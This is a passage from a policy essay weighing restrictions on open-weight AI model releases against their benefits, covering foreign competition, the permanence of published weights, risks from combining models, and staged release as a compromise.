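Supporters of open release can point to large benefits that a slow regulator could easily destroy. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) describes an industry letter, signed by more than 270 organisations, arguing that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. Truth on the Market adds that a mix of open and private models helps defensive tools spread. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, and that competition among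 the companies hosting them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If American and European developers have to wait for joint tests, their users may download a Chinese model instead, which independent testers have found easier to manipulate. The regulator would then have delayed the safer model without preventing any harm.

Foreign competition is a strong argument against bans, but a weaker one against reports and tests. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a "terrible idea" but says they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) would require safety testing for any model, wherever it comes from. The assembly rule also allows for foreign competition, because it counts only what a release adds. If a Chinese model already gives outsiders the same ability, an American one adds little and can be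 released. The drawback is that the least careful publisher in the world would gradually set the standard for everyone else.

The argument for restriction is that a mistaken release is permanent, because nobody can recall published weights, while a mistaken delay lasts a few months. The released models may also become more dangerous in combination as methods improve. Goemans and colleagues point out that building a better system around an existing model is often cheap, and that a working recipe for doing so spreads freely. Tests on the day of release can't cover recipes invented later. On this view, a developer should keep any substantial component private until it can show that no foreseeable combination is dangerous.

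Hardly any developer could show that. The demand has the same fault as the claim that some unknown adversary might use the CIA's 1947 budget, because it lets a regulator refuse a release without naming the combination it fears. Delay also harms people who need the model for research or to defend their own systems. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems rely on models at or near the frontier. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for powerful base models, which the ordinary thresholds already cover, and much weaker for small specialist models.

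A staged release would partly address the worry about permanence. The developer would first host the model online for a few months without publishing its weights. Outside testers could try combining it with other models, and the developer could still withdraw it. Testers would find fewer combinations than full publication would reveal, because they couldn't merge the model's weights with others unless the developer gave them a secure copy. Small open developers may also be unable to afford a staged release, so regulators should ask for one only when a joint test has revealed a specific concern.
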